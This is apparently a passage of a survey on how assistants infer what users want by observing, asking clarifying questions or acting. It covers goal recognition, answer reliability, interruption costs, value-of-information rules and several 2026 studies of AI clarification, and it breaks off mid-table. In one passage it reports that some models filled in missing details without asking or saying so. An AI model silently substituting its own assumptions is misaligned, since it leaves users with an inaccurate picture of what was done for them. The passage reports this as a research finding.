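An observer can also do something that people with different goals will react to differently. In the office, the assistant could call the lift and see whether the worker walks towards it. If she would do so only when going home, this gives the same 0.10 bits of information as asking "Are you leaving?". That is very little, because she has already turned left and so is probably not leaving. Calling the lift would give much more information at the end of the day, when she is more likely to be leaving.

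In *Provoking Opponents to Facilitate the Recognition of their Intentions*, Bisson, Kabanza and colleagues (2011) developed this idea for video games, where a player can't expect an honest answer from an opponent. Their plan library describes what an opponent with each goal would do and which events would change its behaviour. For each event it could cause, the observer simulates how the opponent would react under every current explanation, then calculates the expected fall in entropy. It acts only if it is uncertain enough about the opponent's goals and expects the provocation to help enough. An ordinary planning program then works out how to cause the event.

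The researchers tested this on 500 scripted opponents, each pursuing two of five behaviours that began in very similar ways. Provocation raised the average probability that the observer identified the right goals from 0.762 to 0.946, and the observer also recognised the goals earlier.

These opponents reacted exactly as the observer's library specified, but human players often won't. Even so, a provocation sometimes made a wrong explanation more likely until later actions ruled it out. Bisson and colleagues also note that their method considers only the opponent's immediate reaction, and that provoking the opponent could leave the observer open to attack.

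The main objection to testing a user this way, rather than an opponent, is that she doesn't know the assistant arranged the event, so she can't decline to react as she could decline to answer a question. Calling the lift is harmless, and helpful if she is leaving. Falsely telling her that the coffee machine is broken would be a lie, even though it would reveal more about whether she wants coffee.

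### Designing the setting so that goals diverge early

An observer's owner who controls the surroundings can change them before anyone arrives. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) introduced a measure called worst case distinctiveness to guide such changes. In its original version, the measure is the length of the longest opening stretch that optimal plans for two different goals can share.

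Their example is an airport hall with domestic flights on one side and international flights on the other. Both gates are four steps ahead of the entrance, so a passenger can walk four steps forward before she has to turn left or right. A single barrier directly in front of the entrance makes her turn at once, which reduces worst case distinctiveness from four to zero. Neither gate becomes further away, because she only changes the order of her steps.

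To calculate the measure, Keren and colleagues imagine two people who start together and have different goals. A planning program finds the shortest pair of routes, counting each step the two take together as slightly less than a full step. The reduction is too small to make either person take a longer route, but it keeps them together for as long as possible. The number of steps they share is the worst case distinctiveness for those two goals. The program repeats this for every pair of goals and takes the largest result.

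To improve the setting, it then searches for actions to forbid, such as walking through a particular gap. It only needs to try actions on the two routes that share the longest stretch, including actions after the routes split, because forbidding any other action would leave both routes open and the shared stretch just as long. It rejects any change that makes a goal harder to reach. If several changes work equally well, it picks the one that forbids the fewest actions.

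A change like this could help in the office. Suppose the owner locks a door between the left-hand corridor and the kitchen without affecting any other route. The kitchen is equally far either way, so nobody has to walk further, but a worker who wants coffee now has to go right. If she goes left, the probability that she is going to the printer is 0.98 instead of 0.63, and the assistant hardly needs to ask. But if she goes right, the kitchen and the exit are now almost equally likely, whereas before the exit was about twice as likely. Worst-case distinctiveness doesn't improve, because the routes to the kitchen and the exit still share the right-hand corridor.

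Many settings can't be improved under these rules. In tests on four kinds of planning problem, the program found improvements for 47% of problems of one kind but only 9% of another. These improvements usually shortened the shared stretch by about three steps.

The 2014 method also assumes that users always take an optimal route and that the observer sees every step. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2015), in *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents*, extended it to users who take less efficient routes, and *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions* extended it to cases where the observer cannot see some steps. But a redesign can make a route less pleasant without making it longer, as when the worker who used to go left to the kitchen for the view loses that view so that the assistant can guess goals better.

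A designer can also use this kind of analysis to hide people's goals from observers. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) treats goal privacy as an aim of its own, and the designer looks for changes that keep the routes to different goals alike for as long as possible. For example, an employer could put the counsellor's office at the far end of the corridor that everyone takes to the kitchen, so that a worker's route doesn't reveal that she is seeing the counsellor until she has almost arrived.

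## What answers are worth and what questions cost

A question's information gain depends on how much the observer can trust the reply. After the worker turned left, asking "Are you going to the printer?" would gain 0.95 bits if she were certain to answer truthfully. If one reply in ten were wrong, it would gain only 0.50 bits, slightly less than the 0.55 bits the assistant gained from watching her turn.

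### An answer is something the user does

A reply is behaviour too, and the observer needs a model of the user to interpret it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use one formula for actions, words and corrections. They treat whatever the user does as a choice from a set of options:

P(c | r) ∝ exp(β × r(ψ(c)))

Here *c* is her choice, *r* is her reward function and β is the rationality parameter. This is the Boltzmann rule with one addition, the grounding function ψ, which translates a choice into something the robot could do. The word "printer" has no reward of its own, so ψ translates it into the assistant printing her pages, which does have one.

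Suppose the worker wants her pages. Having them printed is worth 2 to her, having the coffee machine switched on is worth 0, and having her screen locked is worth −1. With β at 1, she would say "Printer" 84% of the time. People rarely name the wrong place by accident, so a higher β is more realistic for replies. With β at 3, she would say "Printer" 99.7% of the time.

The formula doesn't require her to be honest. She tells the truth here because it gets her the best service. If she thought answering "Printer" would send a confidential document to an open tray, she might say "Kitchen" and release the pages herself.

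The observer also has to know which options the worker was choosing between. Jeon and colleagues point out that a comparison question states the options, while an observer has to guess them and may guess wrong. If the worker doesn't know about the right-hand corridor, her left turn isn't a choice between two routes. When the assistant asks "Printer, kitchen or exit?", both sides know the options. However, if she is going to see a colleague whose desk is near the exit, she may say "Exit" because it is the option closest to her real destination.

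To take a reply at face value, the observer has to assume that she understood the question, wants the observer to know the answer, and knows it herself. These assumptions are often safer than the ones needed to interpret a walk, because the observer doesn't need to know the floor plan, her habits or how much she dislikes a detour. (Her words can't remove the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann proved, but that matters little for a question about where she is going.)

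Each assumption can still fail. "Are you leaving?" could mean leaving the desk or leaving the building. She might also say "Kitchen" half the time, whatever her goal, to make the assistant go away, and answer truthfully the rest of the time. After her left turn, the reply "Kitchen" would then raise the probability that the kitchen is her goal from 0.36 to only 0.53.

### Asking what someone wants and asking why

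People are often wrong about why they did something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered when asked directly.

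People also report influences that had no effect. Some students watched a short documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% said it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people asked for a reason usually look for a plausible cause instead of observing their own thinking. Their reports are therefore accurate when the real cause is noticeable and sounds like a good reason. The position of a pair of stockings, for example, doesn't sound like a good reason for choosing it. The researchers chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often people misreport their reasons in everyday life. But they admit that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

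They accept, however, that people know more than observers do about their own emotions, evaluations and plans, and may know whether they were pursuing a particular intention. An assistant can therefore trust the answer to "What are you trying to do?" more than the answer to "Why did you choose that printer?"

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, argues that sceptics have misread the stocking study. On this view, the study concerns people's knowledge of what caused their decision process, not their ability to observe the process itself. This is a reasonable limit on what the study shows about introspection, but it doesn't help an assistant predict whether the worker would choose the same printer if it stood somewhere else, because that prediction requires knowing what caused the choice.

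More recent experiments found that people can describe some of their choices well. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 participants. In three of them, people made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine attributes, such as a home's size or the quality of a film's plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices.

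The correlation, where 1 would be perfect agreement, averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which made accurate reporting easier, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when these people were excluded. People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% identified their method correctly, compared with 17% expected by chance.

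The researchers also showed each person's choices to a paid observer, who tried to work out the weights. The observers' correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below those of the people who had made the choices. This is evidence against the idea that people rely only on common knowledge to explain their own behaviour.

The experiment shows that nine ratings can recover much of what would otherwise take 100 observed choices to learn, at least when the attributes are in plain view and people have been told at the start to pay attention to how they choose. It doesn't show that asking is more accurate than watching, because the researchers calculated the correct weights from the choices themselves.

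### Preferences formed in answering

A user may have no preference until someone asks for one. In the experiment with social security numbers, for example, irrelevant digits affected how much people would pay for goods. In the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lecture *Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences*, Schilbach (2020) discusses this as "coherent arbitrariness", citing a 2003 paper by Dan Ariely and colleagues. The idea is that a person's first valuation can be arbitrary, while later ones are consistent with it. Someone who names too high a price for an ordinary bottle of wine will still name a higher one for a better bottle.

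An assistant that asks "Would you spend more than $600?" may influence the budget it is trying to discover, and comparing the answer with later ones may not reveal this. Consistent answers are therefore weak evidence that the person had the preference before the conversation.

Open questions have the same problem, because replies also depend on what the user has recently had in mind. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise word pairs, including the pair "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent. That pair made students more likely to name Tide. Across eight such tests, the word pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. Students remembered nearly all the pairs but explained their answers in other ways, such as saying that Tide was the best-known detergent.

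An answer formed on the spot can still be useful. If the worker has never thought about whether she wants her pages stapled, asking lets her decide, but the assistant should be careful about treating her reply as a lasting preference.

### Whether to trust words or deeds

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which observers infer from their choices. The usual argument for relying on choices is that talking takes little effort, and people don't always act as they say they would. Bibb Latané and John Darley found in many experiments that people were less likely to help someone in distress when there were more witnesses. Participants insisted that the other witnesses hadn't influenced them. People who only heard the experiments described also predicted that other witnesses wouldn't affect their own behavior.

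A person's feelings and behaviour can also seem to disagree. In a 1967 experiment by Stuart Valins and Alice Ray, people who feared snakes heard what they thought was their own heartbeat, which stayed calm when they saw pictures of snakes. They then went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were fake, but didn't report being less afraid.

These results are a good reason to use past behaviour to predict what people will do, but a weaker reason to use it to infer what they want. For example, a bystander who does nothing may sincerely want to help.

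The stocking study is a problem for both asking and watching, because people's explanations were wrong and their picks were misleading. An observer that applied the Boltzmann rule to those picks with β = 1 would conclude that the stockings on the right were worth about 1.4 units more than those on the left, although they were identical.

Questions can also cover situations that haven't arisen. An observer that has only seen the worker walk through the printer room to the kitchen can ask what she would do if someone locked the door between the two rooms. Her reply is a prediction and may be wrong, but the observer couldn't get it by watching her in the unchanged office.

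Which evidence is better therefore depends on what the assistant has to decide. When it decides whether to help the worker smoke, it should give more weight to her resolution to stop than to her habit of smoking every morning. If it combined her words and her habit as noisy evidence of a single reward function, as Jeon and colleagues' formula allows, it could conclude that she mildly enjoys smoking and miss a conflict that it could ask her about.

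### What interruptions cost

Answering a question also takes time and attention, and this burden may not show up in the speed or quality of the user's work. *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) describes an experiment with 48 people, most of them German university students. Each played a human resources manager just back from holiday who had to answer three sets of 12 emails. During two of the sets, a "supervisor" telephoned or sent an instant message about every two minutes, and the participant had to respond immediately. The questions in one of these sets were about human resources, such as how many employees were in the department that day, and those in the other were about unrelated matters, such as how many hot dogs to buy for 240 employees.

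| | No interruptions | Questions on the same topic | Questions on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the emails, excluding interruptions | 22.8 minutes | 20.3 minutes | 20.6 minutes |
| Average errors | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Stress, out of 20 | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration, out of 20 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Time pressure, out of 20 | 11.0 | 12.7 | 12.2 |

People worked faster when the supervisor interrupted them, without making more errors. Mark and colleagues suggest that people hurried, and wrote shorter emails, to make up for the time they expected to lose. The times in the table leave out the time spent on the interruptions, so they don't show that people finished sooner overall. An observer that measured only speed and errors would miss the stress.

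Questions on the same topic were about as stressful as unrelated ones, so a clarifying question can add stress even when it concerns the user's current task. But the supervisor's questions didn't help participants with their emails, whereas a good clarifying question can save the user from correcting the result. Each set also lasted only about 20 minutes, so the experiment can't show whether people would get used to frequent questions or become more stressed.

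### Questions before a chatbot's answer

A chatbot usually asks its question while the user is waiting for a response, so it doesn't interrupt other work. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues studied this situation in *Is That Clear?* (2026) with 180 people recruited online. Half got an answer straight away, and the other half first answered two clarifying questions. Each person worked through three of six everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat, buying a car or planning a trip to New York.

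Every decision had three parts, each with a strict requirement and a preference left open. A smart lock, for example, had to be installed within a week, but the participant could choose to install it herself or have someone else do it. The questions covered the preferences in two of the three parts, and the answers determined which prewritten paragraphs appeared in the response. One of each person's three responses met every requirement, and the other two each broke one.

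| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Feeling that it understood what mattered, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt need to double-check, out of 7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Time spent reviewing a response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

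The questions seemed to add little work, since only 17% of the people who answered them agreed that they required extra effort. Requests for changes based on personal preference also fell, from 19% of responses to 11%. This could be because the answers captured preferences people already had, or because choosing an option gave them a preference they hadn't had before.

A drawback is that people also accepted more flawed responses after answering questions. Acceptance rose by 15 percentage points for correct responses and 13 for flawed ones, so people seem to have become more willing to accept any response rather than worse at telling good ones from bad. They identified the mistake in 30% of flawed responses after answering questions and in 38% without them, a difference too small to be reliable. Two-thirds of the responses in the experiment contained a mistake. The extra willingness to accept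 responses would do less harm with an assistant that is usually right.

People accepted 60% of responses with a mistake in one of the parts the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when the mistake was in the one part it hadn't asked about. For example, a participant who had chosen to fit the lock herself might get a paragraph that respected this choice but gave a two-week delivery time, too late for the one-week deadline. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people may feel a part is settled once they have discussed it, or may look less closely at a paragraph that matches their choice. The experiment can't show which explanation is right. Either way, an assistant has good reason to check its work most carefully on the parts it has asked about.

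Measured trust didn't differ significantly between the groups, although 81% of those who answered questions agreed that being asked had made them trust the response more. This resembles the students' mistaken reports about the power saw, but the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest difference. The decisions were also imaginary, and people might check more carefully before spending their own money.

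### Training an assistant to use fewer questions

If users will answer only a few questions, each question has to recover as much missing information as possible. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* describes a way to train an assistant to do this with image requests. The researchers had a language model break detailed written descriptions of photographs into separate details. They hid between 1 and 15 details from each description and had a model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. A simulated user knew the full description but revealed only what the assistant asked about.

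After its questions, the assistant wrote a new description of the image. Its reward was the share of hidden details that this description contained:

reward = hidden details recovered / hidden details

For each request, the program ran 32 conversations and compared each conversation's reward with the average. It then adjusted the assistant, a language model called Qwen3-8B, to make the choices in the higher-reward conversations more likely. A detail the assistant could guess from the request alone would usually appear in all 32 descriptions and so give no conversation an advantage.

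On new requests, with one question allowed for each hidden detail, the untrained model recovered 28% of the details and the trained one 78%. Without asking anything, they recovered 15% and 14%, so training improved the questions, not the guessing. The trained model was less good at deciding when to stop asking. When it could choose how many questions to ask, it asked fewer and recovered fewer details. Training it with simulated users who might lose patience didn't make it better at dealing with them.

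The researchers then tested both models with 76 people over 456 rounds. In each round, a participant saw a photograph and wrote a request for an image that would match it as closely as possible. The assistant then asked up to 15 questions, one at a time, and the participant could stop answering at any point. An image generator made an image from the assistant's final description. The similarity figures measure how much closer the final description and image came to the original photograph than a description and image based on the first request alone.

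| Average per round | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity of the description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity of the image | 0.009 | 0.016 |

With the trained assistant, people answered about two fewer questions, finished sooner and got closer matches. But each question was about 21 words longer, and each answer about 17 words longer, after the researchers adjusted for differences between the photographs. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of burden on its own. The researchers didn't ask people whether the extra back-and-forth or the extra reading and writing felt like more effort.

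The gains in similarity roughly doubled, but they were small for both assistants, and the measure can't show whether people liked the resulting images more. Participants could also look at the photograph throughout, so they had something definite in mind when they answered, as in Twenty Questions.

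## Deciding whether to keep watching, ask or act

An assistant that isn't sure what a user wants can act on a guess, ask her, or leave her alone. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz set out a rule for choosing among these options and illustrated it with LookOut, a program that helped people arrange meetings in Microsoft Outlook. LookOut had learned from about 500 messages that called for the calendar and 500 that didn't. Each time a user opened an email, it estimated from the wording the probability that she would want to see her calendar or make an appointment. It then did nothing, asked whether she wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for her to check.

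### LookOut's two thresholds

The rule needs a number for how good each outcome would be for the user. Horvitz puts these values on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose they are as follows:

| | She wants the calendar | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| LookOut opens it | 1 | 0 |
| LookOut asks | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| LookOut does nothing | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Doing nothing is worth something even when she wants the calendar, because she can open it herself. If *p* is the probability that she wants it, the expected value of each option is:

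Act: 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p)

Ask: 0.9 × p + 0.65 × (1 − p)

Do nothing: 0.3 × p + 0.8 × (1 − p)

The program picks the option with the highest expected value. If it couldn't ask, it would act whenever *p* was above this threshold:

p* = harm / (harm + benefit)

Compared with doing nothing, an unwanted action loses 0.8 (the harm) and a wanted action gains 0.7 (the benefit), so the threshold is 0.53. When the program can also ask, it uses two thresholds instead. It does nothing when *p* is below 0.20, asks when *p* is between 0.20 and 0.87, and acts when *p* is higher.

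The thresholds change with the user's circumstances. If she is concentrating on something else, a question might be worth only 0.8 when she wants the calendar and 0.5 when she doesn't. The program should then ask only if the probability that she wants it is between 0.38 and 0.71. Horvitz adds that a large screen lowers the threshold for acting because an unwanted calendar is less of a nuisance. Being in a hurry also lowers it, because the user loses more if she has to open the calendar herself. LookOut's users could enter their own values or set the two thresholds directly.

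LookOut also made wrong guesses less disruptive. If it couldn't tell which day an email meant, it showed the whole week instead of picking a day. If the user ignored its question, its animated character waited for a time that depended on how likely she was to want help, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Horvitz reports no measurements of how often LookOut made the right choice, so his paper supports the reasoning but doesn't show that the program pleased its users.

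### The corridor decision in numbers

The same rule works with several goals. After the worker turned left, the printer had a probability of 0.63, the kitchen 0.36 and the exit 0.01. Suppose the right help is worth 1 to her, the wrong help −1 and no help 0. Getting her pages ready is then worth 0.63 − 0.37, or 0.26, on average. If the assistant asks where she is going and she answers truthfully, it can give the right help every time, which is worth 1. Asking is therefore better if the question's burden on her is less than 0.74 on the same scale.

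That 0.74 is the value of information:

value of information = expected value of the best action after the answer − expected value of the best action now

| Situation | Best choice without asking | Value after an answer | Most a question may cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers are always right | 0.26 (get the pages ready) | 1 | 0.74 |
| One answer in ten misleads | 0.26 (get the pages ready) | 0.80 | 0.54 |
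| Answers are right, and a wrong act costs 0.2 to put right | 0.93 (get the pages ready) | 1 | 0.07 |
| Answers are right, and wrong help is worth −5 | 0 (do nothing) | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, the assistant does whatever the worker says, so it gives the right help nine times in ten, which is worth 0.9 − 0.1. It could do slightly better by weighing her reply against her left turn. If misleading answers name either wrong place equally often, then after the reply "Exit" the probability is only 0.19 for the exit and 0.52 for the printer. If the assistant gets the pages ready in that case, asking is worthwhile as long as the question reduces the total value by no more than 0.58.

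The third row shows how much corrections matter. If a wrong guess and its correction lower the result's value to the worker from 1 to 0.8, acting at once is worth 0.63 × 1 + 0.37 × 0.8, or 0.93, so even a brief question may not be worth her time. The coffee machine fits this row because she can switch it off again. A confidential document in an open tray belongs in the last row because she can't undo a colleague reading it.

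### Waiting for another action

The assistant can also keep watching. Suppose the worker will soon reach a door where the assistant can tell for certain where she is going, but help at that point is worth only 0.8 because her pages won't be ready when she arrives. Waiting is then far better than acting now, and a question is worth asking only if interrupting her reduces the value of the help by less than 0.2. If there is also a 30% chance that the help will come too late to be any use, waiting is worth 0.56, and that limit rises to 0.44. Waiting achieves nothing if the next stretch of corridor leads to both the printer and the kitchen.

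LookOut also waited before offering help, because people didn't want it until they had read the message. Horvitz measured how long several users spent on an email before opening the calendar themselves. They spent longer on longer messages, but the time levelled off beyond a certain length. LookOut set its delay to match these times, and it could learn an individual user's timing by watching them.

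Waiting is riskier when the assistant is already working on the task. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how an answer becomes less useful as the work proceeds. They gave AI systems tasks with a piece of information missing, such as what the user wanted produced or which data to use, and supplied it partway through. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

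| When the information arrived | Using software tools, goal missing | Using software tools, data source missing | Repairing code, goal missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

Gulati and colleagues explain the losses by the work that the assistant has already committed to:

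value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

Here C(t) is the share of actions so far that depended on the missing information. Almost all of an assistant's actions depend on the goal, but only some depend on a particular data source. In the tool tasks, learning the goal therefore helped a great deal at first and hardly at all by the later stages.

They also claim that any clarification after the halfway point leaves the assistant worse off than if it had never asked, but in their own code repair results, learning the goal 90% of the way through still raised the success rate from 0.46 to 0.71. Each column covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and AI system, so the ups and downs within a column mean little. On a third set of tasks, in a simulated company, the systems failed so often even with full information that when they learned the goal made no clear difference.

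### One game for actions, answers and corrections

The calculations so far assume that the worker walks and answers the same way whatever the assistant does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead treats the user and the observer as partners in a game, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on the situation, what each of them does, and a quantity θ that describes what the user wants. The user knows θ, but the observer has only a prior over its possible values. At every step both may act, and each sees what the other has done.

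This definition makes no distinction between watching and asking. Asking a question is one of the observer's actions, and it carries a penalty in the shared reward. Walking down the corridor, replying and making a correction are all user actions, and all are evidence about what she wants, as in Jeon and colleagues' formula. If the worker turns left, says "Printer" and later cancels a print job, the observer applies Bayes' rule to all three. It needs no separate rule about when to ask, because the best strategy for the game already includes asking whenever the expected benefit outweighs the penalty.

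Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the observer doesn't need to remember the whole history, because there is always a best pair of strategies that depends only on the present situation and the observer's posterior over θ. This makes the game much easier to solve than most games in which two partners know different things, since it becomes a problem for a single decision-maker. That problem has one hidden state for each combination of situation and θ, so an office with 100 situations and three goals has 300 hidden states. Such problems are still hard, but Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to solve them that needs exponentially less computation and doesn't require the user to be perfectly rational.

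The game also shows why a user who knows the observer is learning from her shouldn't always act as she would alone. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a user first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the user and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1.

Suppose θ is 0.52. If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04 to her. The robot then infers only that θ is above a half and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8, though she would have preferred 50 of each, worth 50. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04 on her own work, but a robot that interprets this signal correctly makes 50 of each, which gains her 3.2. Teaching the robot this way benefits her whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. An observer that assumes she is acting only for herself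 would miss the signal, because one of each is her best choice on its own only when θ is exactly a half.

The best pair of strategies depends on the two players having agreed in advance how to interpret each other's actions. Real users haven't done this, and the worker may not know that an assistant expects her to teach it. Under the definition, she also knows θ and it never changes, which doesn't fit someone who forms a preference only when the assistant asks about it.

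### Reading instructions and actions together

People often give instructions that make sense only in light of what they are doing. In a test case from *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024), a user puts three plates on a table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" She doesn't say how many, but an assistant can infer from the plates that she wants three of each.

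Their program, CLIPS, plays a simplified assistance game. It assumes the user has a goal and makes a joint plan for her own actions and the assistant's. She then carries out her part, favouring actions that take less effort according to the Boltzmann rule. At any step she may also speak, by picking a few important actions from the next part of the plan and putting them into words. CLIPS uses a language model to estimate how likely she would be to choose those words for those actions.

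CLIPS then uses Bayes' rule to combine what she did with what she said. Suppose the worker turns left and says, "Could you switch my screen off?" She might say this with probability 0.2 if she were heading for the kitchen or the exit, but only 0.01 if she were heading for the printer. Her request is equally likely for the kitchen and the exit, while her left turn alone favours the printer. Combining the two gives the kitchen a probability of 0.89.

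CLIPS leaves its own actions out of the evidence it uses to infer the user's goal, as Goldman and colleagues' model did. Otherwise, an assistant that was standing still could treat its own idleness as part of the user's plan and conclude that her goal is one she can reach without help.

The assistant then chooses the action with the highest expected value across all the goals that remain possible. That action may not be the best one for any single goal. For instance, before the worker speaks, the assistant could open a door on the way to both the printer and the kitchen. If opening it is worth 0.3 to her for either destination and nothing if she is leaving, its expected value is 0.30, compared with 0.26 for getting her pages ready.

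Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on a puzzle in which the user wants one of four gems behind locked doors, and on household tasks such as laying a table. CLIPS inferred goals more accurately and gave more useful help than programs that used only the user's actions or followed her words literally. It also beat GPT-4V, then OpenAI's model for text and images, and its judgements were close to those of human raters. Far more capable models have since replaced GPT-4V, so that comparison is now mainly of historical interest. The advantage over the other programs is more lasting, because better reasoning can't replace the evidence a program loses by ignoring either the user's words or her actions.

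CLIPS never asks questions, because its method of choosing actions assumes that all doubt about the goal will be gone after the next step. Under that assumption, using the step to ask a question has no benefit.

### Estimating what an answer would change

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, published in September 2026, describes a program called REVOIR that makes this choice in ordinary conversation. REVOIR treats the conversation as an assistance game. Nobody can list everything a user might want, so it uses a language model to fill in the parts that the theory leaves open.

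In REVOIR, the model first writes several guesses about what the user wants and scores how well each fits the conversation. These scores serve as the guesses' probabilities. The model then proposes one or more actions and rates each against every guess. The value of acting now is the average rating, weighted by the probabilities, minus any penalty.

To find the value of asking, the model writes several questions. For each question, REVOIR draws one of the guesses, has the model play a user who wants that, and records the simulated answer. It updates the probabilities, finds the best action under the new probabilities, and averages the results over the possible answers. It then subtracts a penalty for reading the question and writing the answer. In the tests on ambiguous questions, messages within a word limit had no penalty, and the penalty rose to 1 for messages twice the limit.

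If the user can correct the assistant, REVOIR also simulates what she would say after a wrong action and how well the next attempt would go. This adds to the value of acting now. The program asks only if:

value of asking > value of acting now, including what a correction would teach it

Value of information can rank questions very differently from information gain. Suppose the only thing the assistant can do for the worker is call the lift, which is worth 1 if she is leaving and −1 if she isn't. Asking "Are you going to the printer?" gains 0.95 bits but has zero value, because the assistant wouldn't call the lift whatever she answered. Asking "Are you leaving?" gains only 0.10 bits but has a value of 0.013, because there is a 1.3% chance that she will say yes and make calling the lift worthwhile. Even so, that value is so small that the question is hardly worth asking.

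The researchers compared REVOIR with a version that used information gain. With GPT-5.4-mini, the two were about equally accurate on ambiguous factual questions. But the information-gain version, and another that asked until it was certain enough, needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions as REVOIR. When simulated users could correct wrong answers, REVOIR asked fewer questions than the other methods and needed fewer questions and corrections in total, at least with the small model the researchers used for this comparison.

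A second test involved cooking for users with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. The table shows how many of these preferences the finished meal satisfied.

| Method | Preferences satisfied |
|---|---|
| Rival model that the researchers fine-tuned to ask questions | 44% |
| REVOIR without examples | 49.5% to 51.5% |
| REVOIR with examples of other users' preferences | 56% to 59% |

REVOIR asked about a fifth as many questions as the fine-tuned system. When given examples, it scored about six points higher than a program that always asked, so it seems to have made better use of what it learned. It did this despite having to ask all its questions before it began to cook, while the other systems could ask along the way. But the best version left more than 40% of preferences unsatisfied.

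More reasoning didn't make models ask more questions. The researchers ran GPT-5.4-mini without REVOIR's calculation at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. Other reasoning models behaved similarly. The researchers suggest that these models use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to check whether they have understood the question.

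All of REVOIR's users were simulated. The program's internal model of the user differed from the simulator, which makes the test fairer, but both were language models and may behave alike in ways that people don't. Human annotators checked 89 of the simulator's decisions to accept or reject an answer and agreed with 72. REVOIR also looks only one step ahead, so its choice of questions can be short-sighted.

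### When current systems ask

Most assistants don't calculate the value of a question, and they differ widely in how often they ask. Gulati and colleagues ran three models through 100 sessions each on tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude asked, their first question came about halfway through the task on average. By that point in the tool tasks, learning the goal had lost most of its value.

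The researchers call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier". The label is odd because every task lacked something, though an assistant could complete some of them anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked less but succeeded in 11% of sessions, compared with 3% for GPT-5.2. The models differ in too many other ways to conclude that Claude's questions were better.

More recent models also have distinct habits. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models on 86 everyday tasks in *AGENTHABIT*. When a parent wants to limit a child's tablet use, for example, Claude asks which device it is, while GPT gives instructions for several devices without asking. Models from Qwen and Google often filled in missing details without asking or saying so, whereas most GPT and Claude models stated their assumptions.

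Stating an assumption can be a good substitute for a question. If an assistant begins a travel plan by stating its assumption that the user has a car, she can correct it in a few words. Otherwise, she may book a remote hotel before she notices the mistake. A stated assumption makes a wrong guess less harmful, and in the corridor scene, reducing that harm lowered the largest penalty worth accepting for a question from 0.74 to 0.07.

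A cruder way to stop assistants from asking too much is to limit the number of questions. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested such limits on eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, in simulated customer service and shopping. They scored the demand on the user's attention by giving each question one point, plus up to one point if it was hard to read and up to one more if it wasn't worth asking. Two people compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions and found the higher-scoring one more tiring three-quarters of the time.

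| Most questions allowed | Attention saved | Task score lost, out of 100 | Share of the benefit of asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
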